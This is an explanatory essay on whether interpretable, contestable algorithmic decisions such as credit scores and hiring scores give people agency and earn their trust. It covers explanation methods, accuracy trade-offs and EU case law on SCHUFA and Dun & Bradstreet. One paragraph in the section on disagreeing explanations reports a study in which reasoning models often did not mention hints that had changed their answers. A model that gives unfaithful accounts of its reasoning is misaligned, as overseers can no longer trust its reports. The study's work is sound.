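# Interpretable and contestable algorithmic decisions, and whether they give people agency and earn their trust

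## The argument that understanding leads to agency and trust

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that follows from, or relies heavily on, a computed score or rule. For example, banks refuse loans based on credit scores, employers sort job applicants by predicted fit, public agencies use software to apply eligibility rules, and online platforms close accounts. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The decision maker is the organisation or official that uses the algorithm and is accountable for the result.

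In *The imperative of interpretable machines* (April 2020), New York University computer scientist Stoyanovich and social psychologists Van Bavel and West proposed a way to make algorithmic decisions acceptable to the people they affect. They argued that people who can understand a decision, and contest it if necessary, can exercise agency, and that this ultimately builds trust. This appealing argument combines several separate claims.

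### How a score becomes a decision

Some automated decisions involve no learning from data. For example, a benefits agency may have programmers turn its existing rules into software. Other systems imitate human judgement, as when a school trains a model on the grades teachers gave to past essays. Credit scoring usually uses a third method, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimisation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

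The decision maker first chooses a target, which is a measurable substitute for its goal. For example, a lender that wants good customers may choose repayment as its target. The lender then gathers training data, which are records of past borrowers. Each record lists the borrower's features, such as income or missed payments, and whether they repaid. A statistical procedure finds the weights on those features that best predict repayment. The lender puts a new applicant's features into the resulting formula to get a score, then compares the score with a threshold. People choose the target, the candidate features and the threshold, but the procedure calculates the weights from the data.

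Take an invented lender with a very simple formula:

z = 0.5 × monthly income (thousands of euros) − 0.04 × debt ratio (percent) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

The lender approves if z is at least 0. One applicant's sum looks like this:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, thousands of euros | 2.4 | 0.5 | +1.2 |
| Debt ratio, percent | 30 | −0.04 | −1.2 |
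| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years in job | 4 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a probability of repayment. At z = 0 the probability is 50%, so the lender in effect accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. At z = −0.4 it is about 40%, so the lender refuses.

Many real models have far more features and no such simple weights. Even in this toy model, one missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 0.8 points, exactly as much as another 1,600 euros of monthly income would raise it. This trade-off comes from the repayment records, and the lender's staff may never have discussed whether it is sensible.

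Nor is the toy as far from practice as it looks. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, switched to a new score in March 2026. SCHUFA describes a scale from 100 to 999 and twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that people can add up for themselves. Its earlier score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*

### Why the person refused often cannot see the reason

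Sometimes people are not shown their score. Eightfold, a hiring platform with Microsoft and PayPal among its customers, scores applicants from zero to five on their fit with a job. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (Kulp, 2026) reports that a group of job seekers say they could neither view nor correct the information about them, and that this breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on consumer reports. Eightfold rejects the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide, but the score's existence is not in dispute. The case had reached a federal court in California by April, when Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) noted that the software also labels people, for instance as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human looks at the application.

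In other cases there is nobody to ask. An applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no field for that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor who filled in a form that determined who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered that the person had none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone reading the whole file would have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no way to account for it.

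Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think automated decisions should be compared with bureaucratic ones rather than with the workings of a single mind. Decisions about loans, jobs and benefits were mostly bureaucratic before they were automated, and bureaucracies developed duties to give reasons and correct mistakes precisely because individual officials are hard to understand and often err. The case for those duties still holds when a formula replaces the official, so the common retort that human minds are black boxes too doesn't answer it.

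SCHUFA discloses the points behind its new score, but some customers are still confused. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a collection of complaints from Germany's federation of consumer organisations, includes one from a man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts who felt wronged by a score of 695. Another customer lost points for switching to cheaper providers. Several asked SCHUFA what had changed and got general remarks about the procedure. Advice centres selected these cases between March and May 2026 because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are, and they give only the customers' side. They still pose a problem for the view that publishing the rule is enough.

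### The three questions of the 2020 proposal

Stoyanovich and two colleagues wrote with New York City in mind. In 2018 the city had convened the first task force on automated decision systems in the United States, and a year later the task force recommended fairness, accountability and transparency. The researchers asked how to turn such principles into policy when the public did not trust the government to manage the technology. Their answer was interpretability, the degree to which a given person can understand how a system reaches its results and why it is built that way. Interpretability depends on the person, since the same table of points may be clear to a bank clerk and useless to a customer. Transparency is a weaker requirement, met by making information about a system available whether or not anyone understands it. The field uses the term "interpretability" more loosely, and Zachary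 Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls the concept "both important and slippery".

They organised the proposal around three questions, starting with what there is to explain. An explanation may concern the outcome for one person (this applicant scored −0.4 and did not get the loan) or for a whole group. It may concern the process, meaning the features, weights and threshold. Or it may justify the rules by giving reasons why they are acceptable, such as why years in the job should count at all, or why the threshold for lending is 50% and not 40%. One SCHUFA customer in the vzbv collection asked what their home had to do with their finances. That customer was asking for a justification, which no amount of detail about points would provide.

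When an algorithm learns its rules from data, justifying the rules also means justifying the data. Stoyanovich and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where algorithms trained on historical police records often reproduce past bias against poor or black neighbourhoods. Someone could read every line of such an algorithm and miss the problem, because the bias comes from the records.

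An explanation should suit its audience and purpose. A stakeholder is anyone with a role or interest in the decision: decision subjects, decision makers, developers, auditors, regulators and the public. Most earlier work on interpretability served developers, who want to test and repair a model. A judge or doctor who must take responsibility for a decision needs a different kind of explanation, as does a regulator checking that the system is legal. According to the proposal, people's group identities also affect whom they believe.

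The paper's last question is how to tell whether an explanation works. The paper favours short standard labels for data and models, modelled on nutritional labels for food. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) had tried this idea on a ranking of computer science departments in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*. The paper acknowledges that calorie labels do not always change what people eat. A customer short of money may compare a three-dollar Big Mac at 540 calories with a similarly priced chicken sandwich at 360 and conclude that the burger is the better deal per calorie. That customer understood the label but did not respond as its designers wanted, so a test of comprehension alone cannot settle whether an explanation works.

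### Why the authors wanted two sciences

Computer scientists can produce an explanation and check that it describes the model faithfully. Stoyanovich and colleagues set a similar engineering task when they proposed that the computation itself should generate the labels, at least in part, instead of people writing them by hand as in earlier proposals. But whether readers understand the result, feel fairly treated or act on it is a question about human behaviour, which engineers are no better placed than others to predict.

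Some findings in psychology also contradict what an engineer would expect. People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, so who programmed a system can matter more to them than how accurate it is. In surveys, people approve of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of others, but would prefer not to ride in one. A car designed to minimise total harm might therefore increase it by deterring people from buying a safer technology.

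Researchers have been slow to take up the behavioural half of the programme. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a human study. The figure is probably too low, since the search missed studies that mention participants only in the body of the text. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated their method with users. But Suh and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. Many of the tests they did find were also weak, because they only asked participants whether they thought something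 was explainable, yes or no.

### The argument as five premises

The 2020 comment is three pages long and does not set its argument out in steps. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Decision makers can give people explanations that they understand.
2. These explanations show whether a decision is wrong, or how to change it.
3. People can then get wrong decisions reversed.
4. This gives them agency.
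5. Agency and a fair process produce trust, and the trust is deserved.

Stoyanovich and colleagues argue, in almost these words, that understanding leads to agency and then to trust. The version here adds two elements. The first is that people can get decisions reversed. Stoyanovich and colleagues mention only contesting and challenging decisions, but a right to object that never changes a result would give people little agency. The second is that the trust must be deserved. Without that condition, the argument would count it as a success when people came to trust a bad system. Stoyanovich and colleagues were also less sure of the last step than their conclusion suggests, since their open questions include when transparency will decrease trust.

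The premise about what explanations show covers two different needs. Suppose the lender tells its applicant that with no missed payment the score would have been +0.4 and the loan approved. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change in the input that would have changed the decision. If the applicant did miss the payment, they need to know their recourse, which is what a decision subject can do to get a different decision in future, taking the present one as correct. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else's file, the applicant needs contestability, a way to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. The lender gives the same explanation in both cases, and the applicant may be the only one who knows which case applies.

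Whether a challenge succeeds then depends on the organization that receives it. In human review, a person with the authority and information to change an algorithmic decision reconsiders it. One customer in the vzbv complaints asked SCHUFA for a review and was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. Another knew that the record of how long they had lived at their address was wrong, but could correct it only by providing an official certificate, for a fee.

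Agency here means a person's ability to accept a decision knowingly, plan around it, challenge it or influence the system behind it. Understanding a decision doesn't help people who can't act on it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point to decisions based on unchangeable facts such as country of birth, where a clear explanation would tell people only that they are stuck. In the vzbv cases, some customers felt forced to choose their contracts with an eye to the score. They were planning around the decision, which counts as agency under this definition, but they experienced it as a loss of freedom.

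Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or on the organisation behind it, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make such trust deserved. Reliance is how far people follow an algorithm's output. A loan officer may follow a score every day because the bank insists, without trusting it at all. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the way a decision is reached, as distinct from its outcome. Stoyanovich and colleagues draw on research in which people accept outcomes that do not benefit them as long as they see the process as fair. This gives the argument a second route to trust, which need not depend on reversal or agency. The argument is also most vulnerable here, because perceptions of fairness can be mistaken. A lender with a bad formula and a courteous, well-written refusal letter might earn the same trust as a lender with a good formula.

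## What an explanation of a decision explains

An explanation of a decision can cover the outcome, the process or the justification of the rules, and explaining one may not help a person understand the others. A lender's refusal letter can correctly describe one applicant's score without showing how the lender scores anyone else. It can also print the whole formula without showing whether the formula is a good one. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that lawyers and computer scientists tend to confuse these kinds of explanation.

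### Outcome, process and justification

An applicant learns little about a lender's decision process from an explanation of one outcome. The invented lender can truthfully write to its applicant that it would have approved the loan if not for the missed payment. A cruder lender that refuses everybody with a missed payment could send the same letter. But someone with the same record and an income of 5,000 euros a month would score +0.9 under the invented lender's formula and get the loan, while the cruder lender would refuse them.

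Knowing the process tells applicants more, because they can use the formula to work out their own result if they also know the values the lender used. An applicant who doesn't know that their file contains a stranger's missed payment would calculate +0.4 and find the refusal baffling.

Even the right values don't help if the process is complicated enough. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for people to run in their heads. A model is easier to follow if it is linear (each extra unit of a feature moves the score by the same amount), monotonic (the direction never flips), continuous (no sudden jumps) and low in dimension (few features). The toy lender's score has all four properties, while a model made of several hundred decision trees has hardly any.

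People can also understand what a rule says without being able to make sense of it. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, and quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm on marketers who will choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. That rule is short and clear, but knowing it does not help anyone decide whether it is sound.

Their main example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. A hospital that used the model's score to decide who could safely wait would have held back the care that had kept those patients alive.

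Experts could catch this because the rule was readable and they already knew about asthma. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. No doctor has a ready explanation for that pattern, but it would be wrong to dismiss it just because it is strange. In such cases, Selbst and Barocas want to see how the developers built the model, including the options they tried and dropped and the constraints they worked under. The lender's records, for example, might show how much worse the predictions were when the model left out years in the job, and who chose the threshold.

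Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. The methods it has produced describe what a model did. That description is useful evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the decision was justified, using knowledge that isn't in the model.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation of the process. The oldest kind is the scorecard, which adds up points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a five-line scorecard for the risk that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. For example, it adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 points corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, 1 point to 50% and 2 points to 73.1%. The totals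 are converted to risks by the same logistic function as the lender's, with z equal to the total minus one. An algorithm chose both the lines and the points from data, though the scorecard is simple enough that a probation officer might have drawn it up by hand.

A rule list is shorter still. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The algorithm behind it looks for the list that minimises

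share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Comparing every possible list would take longer than anyone has, so the work lies in proving that whole families of lists cannot win and skipping them. On data from Broward County in Florida, the search took less than a minute.

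Additive models keep the sum but replace each weight with a curve. The first missed payment might lower an applicant's score by 0.8 points and the fifth by only 0.1. A graph for each feature shows how much the feature adds or subtracts at every value. Some versions also include surfaces for pairs of features, such as income and debt.

A table in ICO's *Annexe 2*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, rates short rule lists among the most interpretable techniques and neural networks among the least. According to the table, rule lists get harder to understand as they grow, and linear models as they take in more features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that common additive models also often have surfaces too jagged for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know about the field. Koike replaced these surfaces with simple lopsided bell shapes and matched the accuracy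 of standard additive models on six benchmarks. A model of a type considered interpretable may therefore still need to be simplified before people can understand it.

### Counterfactuals and LIME

Often nobody outside the company can read the model, either because it is too complicated or because the vendor keeps it secret. A second program can then probe it by changing the inputs and recording the outputs. If the lender's formula were hidden, for example, such a program could only submit applications and collect scores.

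To produce a counterfactual explanation, the program looks for a change that would give the applicant the missing 0.4 points. An extra 800 euros of monthly income would be enough, and so would a debt ratio ten points lower, four more years in the job or no missed payment. The program therefore needs a way to choose among them. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, whose proposal Selbst and Barocas discuss, proposed choosing the smallest change to the world, but euros and percentage points have no common unit. Suppose the programmer divides each change by the typical spread among applicants. If incomes typically vary by 1,600 euros and debt ratios by 8 points, the income change counts as 0.5 and the debt change as 1.25, so the letter gives the income change. If incomes vary by only 500 euros, the income change counts as 1.6 and the debt change is smaller.

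Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed application. But the counterfactual leaves out nearly everything else, including the model's weights, other changes that would also alter the outcome, and whether the applicant could make the change at all, which is a question of recourse. Wachter and colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably also need to understand the logic behind the decision.

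LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the hidden model near one applicant. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and gets the model's output for each. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and reports the weights. For this applicant, whose predicted chance of repayment is 40%, the weights would show that another missed payment lowers the predicted chance by about 19 percentage points and another 1,000 euros of income raises it by about 12.

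These figures are accurate only for applicants close to this one. With three more missed payments, the simple sum would put the chance of repayment at minus 17%, while the lender's actual formula gives about 6%. The figures also depend on how far LIME varies the applicant's details. Suppose the lender has a hidden rule that subtracts a further 0.6 points from anyone who earns less than 2,500 euros and has missed a payment. If LIME varies the applicant's income of 2,400 euros by no more than 50 euros, every copy stays below 2,500 euros and income gets its ordinary weight. If it varies income by up to 1,000 euros, many copies rise above 2,500 euros and income gets a much higher weight. The applicant would not learn of the 2,500-euro threshold in either case.

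LIME can still expose a badly flawed model. Its inventors applied it to a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs and found that the model relied mainly on the snow in the background.

### Shapley values and the comparison person

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and another person's. The method starts with the other person's application and changes its values to the applicant's one by one, measuring how much each change moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order of the features, which makes 24 orders for four features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders.

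Take an average applicant with an income of 3,000 euros, a debt ratio of 25%, 0.25 missed payments and five years in the job. That person's score is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is 1.2 points above the refused applicant's −0.4. Because the lender's score is a plain sum, the order of switching makes no difference, and each feature contributes

weight × (applicant's value − comparison value)

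Income contributes 0.5 × (2.4 − 3.0) = −0.3, the debt ratio −0.2, the missed payment −0.6 and the years in the job −0.1. The four add up to the gap of −1.2. The missed payment accounts for half the gap, so the refusal letter would list it first.

But the method doesn't specify who the other person should be. The table adds comparisons with a typical customer the lender accepted and with an applicant who also missed one payment but is otherwise average. Each cell shows the comparison person's value and then the contribution.

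| Feature (refused applicant's value) | Average applicant | Accepted customer | Average applicant with one missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, thousands (2.4) | 3.0: −0.3 | 4.6: −1.1 | 3.0: −0.3 |
| Debt ratio, percent (30) | 25: −0.2 | 20: −0.4 | 25: −0.2 |
| Missed payments (1) | 0.25: −0.6 | 0: −0.8 | 1: 0 |
| Years in job (4) | 5: −0.1 | 6: −0.2 | 5: −0.1 |
| Comparison person's score | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
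| Gap to explain | −1.2 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

When the applicant is compared with an accepted customer, the main reason for the refusal is low income. The missed payment drops out of the explanation if the comparison is with someone who also missed one. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in all three columns, and the arithmetic is right in all of them. In practice, the software usually averages over a sample of people instead of using one person, so someone still has to choose the sample.

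Shapley values also don't show when features act in combination. If we add the hidden penalty of 0.6 points for a low income together with a missed payment, and compare with the average applicant again, each feature gets half the penalty, because it appears only once the method has switched both. Income now contributes −0.6 and the missed payment −0.9. Nobody could tell from these numbers that a raise of 100 euros, to 2,500, would lift the score by 0.65.

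SHAP, the best-known software for this, is popular with lenders. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that SHAP decomposes a prediction whether it is right or wrong. Even if the missed payment was really somebody else's, SHAP assigns it the same −0.6.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is almost enough by itself to determine the model's answer. The procedure adds conditions that the applicant meets and tests them on altered applications, until the model gives the same answer in, say, 95% of those that meet them all. It then selects the passing rule that covers the most cases.

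For the refused applicant, an anchor might be an income of at most 2,400 euros, a debt ratio of at least 30% and at least one missed payment. Anyone who meets these conditions scores at most −0.8 plus 0.1 for each year in their job, so the lender refuses them unless they have held it for at least eight years. If 4% of the people who meet the conditions have done so, the rule holds in at least 96% of cases. The applicant learns from the anchor which conditions were enough for a refusal, but not what they would need to get a loan.

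*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) uses a stricter version of this idea on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Its algorithm accepts only rules that have no exceptions among past cases. For one borrower with a high predicted risk, it found a rule that 700 earlier cases also met, and the model had rated all of them high-risk. This shows that the model treated these cases consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

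### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often gave different explanations of the same model. The practitioners in the study had no principled way to resolve these disagreements. According to the paper, practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations when they choose which models to deploy.

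Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. LIME measures the effect of small changes to the applicant's data, while Shapley values compare the applicant with another person, so they can rank the features differently and both be correct. But the applicant gets only one list of reasons, and the lender chooses the method that produces it. A lender that prefers to cite income rather than missed payments can do so by changing the comparison person.

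*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes penalising a model during training when two explanation methods disagree about it. This should make the letters more consistent, but consistent explanations can still be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model computed. Two methods that both summarise the lender's model as a weighted sum could agree with each other and both miss the cutoff at 2,500 euros.

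Language models raise the same problem in another form because they can write fluent reasons for their own answers. A common test is to add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the written reasons mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this with hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these percentages are out of date, but the test is easy to reuse. A lender could submit the same file with two different postcodes. If the decision changes and the stated reasons never mention the postcode, they omit a factor that affected the decision.

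### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that decision makers should mostly stop relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models from the start. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same function, so nobody would need the black box. Every explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If a method's explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

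An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race to mimic a model that doesn't use it.

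That objection concerns the process. It doesn't refute another finding by the same journalists, which Walmsley (2020) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. This finding concerns outcomes for a group, and the journalists didn't need a theory of how COMPAS works to establish it.

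The claim that explanations must be wrong fits approximations such as LIME best. A counterfactual can be exactly true of a model, and Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a chosen comparison. Their weakness is how much they omit, which Rudin criticizes separately. Still, a true but partial reason may be all an applicant needs to spot a wrong entry in their file.

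Rudin's practical objections do not depend on this point. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, over 70% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see inside it may not know to correct for that. The three-rule list for predicting arrests has error rates similar to COMPAS's on the Florida data, and a judge could check it in seconds. Vendors have little reason to offer such a list, since nobody would pay to license three rules.

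In 2018, FICO helped to set up a well-known public competition on credit scoring. According to Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, entrants were asked to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked, but one team instead sent in a model that was readable throughout. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes that entry, which Rudin co-authored. The model sorts the features into meaningful groups, scores each group and then combines the scores. It was as accurate as the neural networks the team compared it with, so the organisers were wrong to assume that this dataset needed a black box.

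### Whether readable models cost accuracy

A result from one dataset is weak evidence about others. Rudin claims that, in general, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, which includes most credit files. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that explanations computed afterwards are poor, calling them "fool's gold". But they think readable models are sometimes less accurate, including in medicine, and that lawmakers should address the trade-off openly.

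In the largest recent comparison of credit-scoring methods, Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data and measured how well each ranked borrowers by risk. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it is | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
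| Logistic regression | A weighted sum, like the toy lender's | 0.715 |
| CatBoost | A large collection of decision trees | 0.750 |
| TabPFN-3 | A neural network pretrained on many other tables | 0.764 |

So the best black box ranks about five more pairs in a hundred correctly than the classic readable model, and it was ahead on all 14 datasets. The gap between trees and logistic regression is in line with a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), in which combined models gained three to five points. Plain scorecards therefore do give up some accuracy in exchange for being readable. TabPFN-3 is also less readable than anything before it, because it takes in the lender's past cases afresh as context for its predictions and has no formula fitted to that lender to inspect.

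Logistic regression did better on some other measures. Baesens and colleagues found that its average predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, while TabPFN-3 underestimated defaults on every dataset, by 1.4 points on average. A lender can correct this underestimate afterwards, but without the correction its loans would look safer than they are. When the researchers removed defaulted loans from the data until only one loan in 400 was a default, CatBoost did slightly worse than logistic regression.

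The comparison included no additive models, which are where Rudin's case is strongest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes these models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, though it also notes that large collections of trees generally beat neural networks on such data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On yes-or-no predictions, an additive model called the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and most of the others were hard to tell apart. But they compared readable methods only with one another. For the comparison with black boxes, they rely on an earlier study, which they consider strong evidence against a trade-off. They also found that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

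Newer designs may close more of the gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched the black boxes on two datasets and came slightly below the best of them on another. It also beat older interpretable models on almost every dataset, which suggests that those models had been losing some performance.

Rudin would object that all of these contests hold the data fixed. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any given version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models, which helped the team notice and fix errors in the records. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure that benefit, and a lender gets it only if it looks for errors.

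The evidence suggests that a lender loses a few points of accuracy on average by using a plain scorecard, and probably loses less with a good additive model, though nobody has yet shown how much less across a broad set of credit data. Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, and a bank could try to avoid it by citing its black box's advantage of five pairs in a hundred. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how well readable models did on the same task. A regulator could then see whether the bank had tried a good additive model and how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

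## What the law requires organisations to explain

European law lets lenders use opaque algorithms, but it gives the people they refuse a right to an explanation. The right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. A lender could read "meaningful information" as anything from one vague sentence to its whole formula. The EU's highest court settled the question only in 2025, through cases about credit scores.

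### When a score is already a decision

The right to this information depends on Article 22(1), which protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Article 15(1)(h) grants the information "at least in those cases", so the right could be broader, but the credit disputes have mostly been about whether there was an automated decision at all.

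On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in case C-634/21 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The case began when a person whom a lender had turned down asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and argued, plausibly, that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the applicant could demand the logic only from the bank, which doesn't know it, and the bureau, which does, would have no duty to explain it.

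The ruling left applicants with a problem of proof, because they can't see how much weight a bank gave to a score. German courts disagreed about how to handle this. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court presumed that a company which pays for scores is strongly influenced by them, unless someone shows otherwise. Two months later an appeal court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. It didn't expect SCHUFA to help, because a credit bureau knows no more than the applicant about how its customers decide. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, the legal scholar Janal (2026) complained that most German civil courts had responded to the EU rulings by finding new arguments for their old position.

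### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about a phone contract costing ten euros a month. A mobile operator had turned down an Austrian customer ("CK" in the judgment) because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good.

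An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the bureau had broken the law. The bureau sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had been told enough. She went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the bureau should list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

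The CJEU started instead from the purpose of the explanation. Article 22(3) lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which the court reasoned they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for it. Stoyanovich and colleagues had made the same link between understanding and contesting five years earlier. The court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result, and the person must be able to tell which data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and the organisation must provide it even if the model is complicated.

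A bureau can't meet this test by sending a phone customer only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The law therefore requires a degree of interpretability as well as transparency. An expert might still need the formula to check the explanation.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. They left the Vienna court to decide whether such a counterfactual explanation would be enough in CK's case. This suggestion is in some tension with the duty to explain principles, because lenders with quite different rules can truthfully give the same counterfactual. A careful lender would therefore describe its method as well.

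LG Bayreuth took a related approach when it ordered SCHUFA to state what the score would have been without each item of data. The score without the missed payment is useful to the refused applicant. But removing the income treats the applicant as earning nothing and lowers the score to −1.6, and it's hard to see how anyone could use that number.

The explanation CK received also didn't match the decision. The CJEU held that she could demand the credit profile the phone company had received, and that the bureau would have to explain why the profile differed from what it had told her. People can also check their own data under the opening words of Article 15(1), whether or not they get an explanation of the logic.

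### Trade secrets and the four German judgments

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute under which secrecy normally prevailed was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

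German bureaus had long had stronger protection. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled under an older data protection law that the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups were trade secrets, and that these took precedence over the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025, conference presentation). On 21 October 2026 the same court returned to the subject in four cases against SCHUFA, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores that its customers had received over the past year. The table included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history. The two sides disagreed about how much each type had contributed to the score.

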